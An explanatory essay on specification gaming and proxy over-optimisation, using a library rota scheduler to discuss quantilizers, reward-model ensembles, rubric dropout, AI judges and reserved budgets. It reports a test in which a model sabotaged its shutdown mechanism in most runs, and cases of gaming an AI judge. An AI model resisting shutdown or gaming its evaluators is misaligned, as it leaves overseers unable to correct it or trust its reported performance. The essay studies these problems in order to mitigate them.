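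Even if the council correctly senses a decline, the scheduler may not be the cause. Fewer confused visitors may be coming because a bus route has closed. Or the scheduler may be doing harm that a new housing charity makes up for. Neth adds that institutions can have legal reasons to keep a failing target, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. Catalini and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, but in only seven of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. A program that only prints rotas couldn't do this, but an agent that controls its own computer might.

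### Limiting the search

Designers can also reduce optimisation pressure from the start. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean settling on an option that is good enough. A satisficing scheduler might accept any rota that produces 1,050 loans, but that could include a rota that closes the help desk. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses another objection, that a very capable system might satisfice by building a maximiser.

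Jessica Taylor's quantilizer sets a more precise limit. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It then ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

Suppose the library's managers have drafted 1,000 rotas, all equally likely under the base distribution. The number of loans each would produce is normally distributed, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 50. Five of the rotas would do serious harm by closing the help desk when housing forms are due, but nobody knows which five. In the worst case, they are the five that would produce the most loans.

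| How the library picks a rota | Expected loans | Highest possible chance of a harmful rota |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| At random from the top 10% | 1,088 | 5% |
| At random from the top 1% | 1,133 | 50% |
| The one with the most loans | 1,162 | 100% |

Choosing from the top 10% keeps more than half of the extra loans and limits the risk to one in 20. In general, a quantilizer takes any action at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. So if the managers' rotas do an average of *k* units of unmeasured harm, the quantilizer's do at most *k*/*q* on average, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. When *q* is 0.1, that limit is ten times the managers' average.

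Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee needs a limit on how good the unmeasured features can be. Suppose half the rotas are very good for visitors in ways nobody records and half are very bad, so the average is neutral. The rotas with the most loans might all be very bad ones. If there is no limit to how good a rota can be, the average can stay neutral however bad those rotas are.

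Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward without falling, but the proxy was how far it leaned. The system that maximised the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three tasks. But a system that imitates people is the fairer comparison, since imitation is even safer than quantilizing. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, and quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two.

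MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the library's scheduler would have a similar problem. If it picks a new rota from the top 10% every night, and each rota has a 5% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful rota in 30 nights is about 79%.

The base distribution also has to be trustworthy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Old rotas are a reasonable source for a library, but if past managers never sent anyone to housebound readers, a quantilizer based on those rotas won't either.

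Best-of-*n* sampling imposes a similar limit. If the library draws ten old rotas and uses the one with the most loans, the chance that any of the ten is harmful is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a limit on how far this method can move a system from its usual behaviour. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.4 for ten draws and 5.9 for a thousand.

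Staying close to the system's starting point doesn't guarantee safety, however, because the proxy may have a flaw nearby. Wahi reports a case in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. Designers can also penalise a system for moving too far from its usual behaviour, which is a form of regularisation. But *MONA* points out that the right strength is hard to judge, especially when nobody can detect the failure as it happens.

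### Several proxies at once

The council could give its scheduler three targets, such as loans, completed housing forms and visitors' ratings, and tell it to maximise whichever is lowest compared with last year. A rota that raised loans by 20% but cut completed forms by 30% would score no more than 0.7. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they train several reward models and use the lowest score. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that ensembles don't eliminate it, because all the models can make the same mistake.

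As Neth notes, a set of proxies can still leave out something that matters. If none of the library's three targets reflects home visits, the scheduler will end the visits, because the hours they take could be used to raise all three targets.

A rubric is also a set of proxies, and a system can learn tricks that satisfy each criterion without making the answer better. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the target less predictable by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria to keep the scores comparable. An answer that relies on a trick for one criterion is then rewarded for it only when that criterion is kept, while an answer that is good in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain.

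They trained models on medical and scientific questions with a cheap AI grader, and had a stronger one score answers to other questions. Without dropout, the strong grader's scores rose, peaked and fell. For the largest model, its highest scores and its average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600) were:

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
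|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The late gain of seven points in science was the largest in the study. The largest in medicine was three points, for a smaller model. Dropout mainly slowed the decline and barely changed the peaks. By the end of training, the science score had still fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria missing, compared with 21.5 points with none missing. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training, because stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a score about ten points higher than using dropout and continuing.

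Leaving out 60% of the criteria made the medical score slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what matters. Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria both cover clear language and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together improved the results further.

The strong grader also worked from rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether dropout protects anything that the rubrics leave out.

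### Rules for choosing and retiring metrics

People still have to decide which measures to use and when to give them up. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco propose rules for the bodies that oversee AI, and call for several measures that constrain one another instead of one combined score. For a hiring system, one measure might track how well it identifies suitable candidates, another whether it selects equal shares of different groups, and a third whether it works as well for applicants from new settings. A combined score could hide a loss on one of these behind a gain on another.

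They would also have every major evaluation framework expire on a set date unless someone showed that it still measured what it was meant to. Independent reviewers would look for signs of decay, such as scores suddenly approaching the maximum, the best systems bunching together, or gains on a test failing to appear in real use. The library's loan target, for example, could lapse every two years unless a reviewer from another city found that the branches with the most loans were still serving visitors well.

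The essay's example of the Hubble telescope shows why the reviewer should come from outside. NASA launched Hubble in 1990 with a mirror that was wrong by about two microns. Its contractor had tested the mirror with faulty equipment, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

These rules fit the evidence on Campbell's law, since independent tests and surveys exposed inflated figures in Kentucky and England. But changing a measure every two years makes long trends harder to see, and an official could use the expiry date to drop an embarrassing figure. The Issues in Science and Technology essay gives no measured results and argues that existing institutions can't yet work this way.

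### When an AI judge selects a clinical system

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent check in more detail. Some clinics use AI "scribes" to write up appointments and AI judges to grade the notes. Suppose a scribe leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge's rubric doesn't cover such instructions. If the clinic keeps whichever version of the scribe scores highest, the omission may become more common.

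AI judges are bad at noticing what is missing. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling complete notes from notes with a fact removed. High agreement with doctors can hide this weakness. If doctors consider five of 100 notes unsafe and an AI judge passes all 100, it agrees with the doctors 95% of the time but catches none of the unsafe ones. Adding more judges may not help. In one evaluation of a system that advises on children's care, panels of AI judges agreed with doctors no more closely than the best single judge did.

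Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want an independent test before a version that a judge has selected replaces the old one:

1. Set aside cases that played no part in developing either version.
2. Decide in advance what result the new version must achieve.
3. Ask assessors who had no role in the selection to compare the versions, without telling them which is which or what the judge's scores were.
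4. After release, go back to the old version if clinical performance falls short, even if the judge's scores are rising.

Test cases stop being independent once developers use the results to make further changes, so a clinic needs a supply of new cases or strict limits on repeated testing. Broad changes that are risky and hard to reverse also need a trial with real patients.

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study that shows what an AI judge's score can miss. A new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from another company's model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues present their own requirements as proposals that still need testing.

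### Why automation outruns checking

All these safeguards require someone to check results, and some results are far more expensive to check than to produce. Catalini and colleagues build an economic model around this difference. A machine takes over a task when it can do the task for less than a person's wage. People check the result only if checking costs less than they are willing to spend on it. This creates four zones, shown here with examples from a library:

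| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe Industrial Zone": recording loans | "Runaway Risk Zone": advice on housing forms, where a mistake may surface a year later |
| **Expensive to automate** | "Human Artisan Zone": repairing a torn atlas | "Pure Tacit Zone": comforting a distressed visitor |

In the model, the cost of checking a task is *w* · *t*/*S*, where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long the true result takes to appear and *S* is the checker's experience. If *w* is £40, *t* is 10 and *S* is 2, a check costs £200. Someone with twice the experience could do it for £100 at the same wage. But if experienced checkers are scarce and charge £70, the cost falls only to £175.

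Suppose machines can do 80% of tasks more cheaply than people, people have the time and experience to check 50%, and 40% of tasks fall into both groups. Half of the machines' work then goes unchecked. Cheaper computing might raise the 80% to 95%, but it wouldn't give people more time or experience for checking. It could reduce their experience, because junior librarians who never handle routine forms won't learn to recognise bad advice. Using one AI to check another would make checking cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots.

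The model isn't based on measured costs, so it is mainly useful for explaining why automation and checking may spread at different rates. It also suggests that if a council moves money towards whatever shows cheap, measurable results, comforting distressed visitors will lose funding even though no machine has taken over that work.

### Reserved budgets, lotteries and decisions without a score

The most direct protection is a budget that the system can spend only on what the proxy omits. This applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep strong incentives away from work that is hard to measure. But a reserved budget can shrink, or pay for the wrong things. When England's local councils took over public health in 2013, the government gave them a grant reserved for it. The next year the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found some councils using the money to support other services that faced cuts.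 The government later cut the grant by about a quarter per person in real terms.

A reserve determines how much an activity gets, but not who receives it. Some research funders choose recipients by partial lottery. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and has money for 20. Reviewers reject the 50 weakest, fund five that are clearly outstanding, and draw the other 15 at random from the remaining 45. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for one type of grant, drawing from proposals that reviewers judge to be sound and think could lead to something new.

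Lotteries make most sense when reviewers can't reliably rank the proposals in the middle. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and found essentially no agreement about their quality. All 25 had eventually won funding, so reviewers might agree more about weak proposals. A lottery also gives applicants no reason to keep polishing a proposal once it qualifies, and it lets unusual ideas that a scoring formula would always place just below the cutoff sometimes win. Applicants can still write to please the reviewers who decide what qualifies, and a lottery wastes information if those reviewers could have picked the better projects.

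The third option is for a person to decide without a score. A librarian can see that one visitor needs an hour and another only wants directions, and she can change her mind halfway through. She may also favour people she likes. Formulas have usually done at least as well as people when outcomes are later recorded, so her discretion is easiest to defend when they aren't. Deciding case by case also takes time. A citizens' panel could review the broad choices once a year, but someone would still have to decide whom to help each day.

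These methods can work together. The library could reserve hours for help, let librarians decide how to use them, and draw lots when more housebound readers want a visit than there is time for. (For weekly visits, taking turns would be fairer still.)

### Choosing how many hours to reserve

Suppose the council reserves a minimum number of hours for help and lets the scheduler maximise loans with the rest. The scheduler gains nothing from helping visitors, so it will never give them more than the minimum. The number that the council intended as a floor therefore becomes the actual amount of help, and these are the results under the two assumptions about value used earlier:

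| Hours reserved for help | Value if √*m* + √*u* | Value if 3√*m* + √*u* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| 10 | 12.65 | 31.62 |
| 25 | 13.66 | 30.98 |
| 50 | 14.14 | 28.28 |

The best reserve is 50 hours if lending and help matter equally, but 10 if lending matters three times as much. A council that reserved 50 hours and was wrong about the weights could do worse than if it had reserved none. With 25 hours reserved, the library does better than with no reserve in both cases, and loses at most 0.64 compared with the best division. A council that can't decide between the two assumptions could reserve about 24 hours, which minimizes its largest possible loss.

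So the council has to decide which weights for help are reasonable, though it doesn't need an exact one. It can't decide this from the loan figures. If some residents think help matters five times as much as lending, the table leaves out their view, and 25 hours will seem far too few to them.

The council must also decide who schedules the help hours. A scheduler that maximises loans will put all 25 where they reduce loans least, perhaps early on Monday, when hardly anyone needs help. Librarians should set the times of the help hours before the scheduler fills in the rest. Even then, the rota records only that someone was at the help desk, and a manager under pressure could ask that person to process returned books while there.

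### Evidence from outside the laboratory

To test whether any of these remedies works in practice, researchers would need to measure an outcome that neither the system nor its managers were trying to improve. The system would have to search as hard as it does in ordinary use, and for long enough to go wrong. A dropout study that ended at step 200 would have found little benefit, because the scores separated mainly after their peak. Researchers should also assign the remedy at random, because otherwise an unrelated event such as a bus route closing could make a good remedy look useless.

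A city with 12 branches could run such a trial for two years. All 12 would use the scheduler, and six, picked at random, would also reserve 25 hours for help. Before starting, the council would write down what counts as success and what would make it end the trial early. Interviewers who didn't know which branches had the reserve would ask visitors whether they got the help they came for, and check a year later whether those with housing problems still had a home. If the reserve made no difference, all six branches with it would outperform all six without it by chance only once in 924 trials.

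To reach people who had stopped coming, the library could write to everyone who held a card when the trial began and ask the charities that visit housebound readers to pass on the questions.
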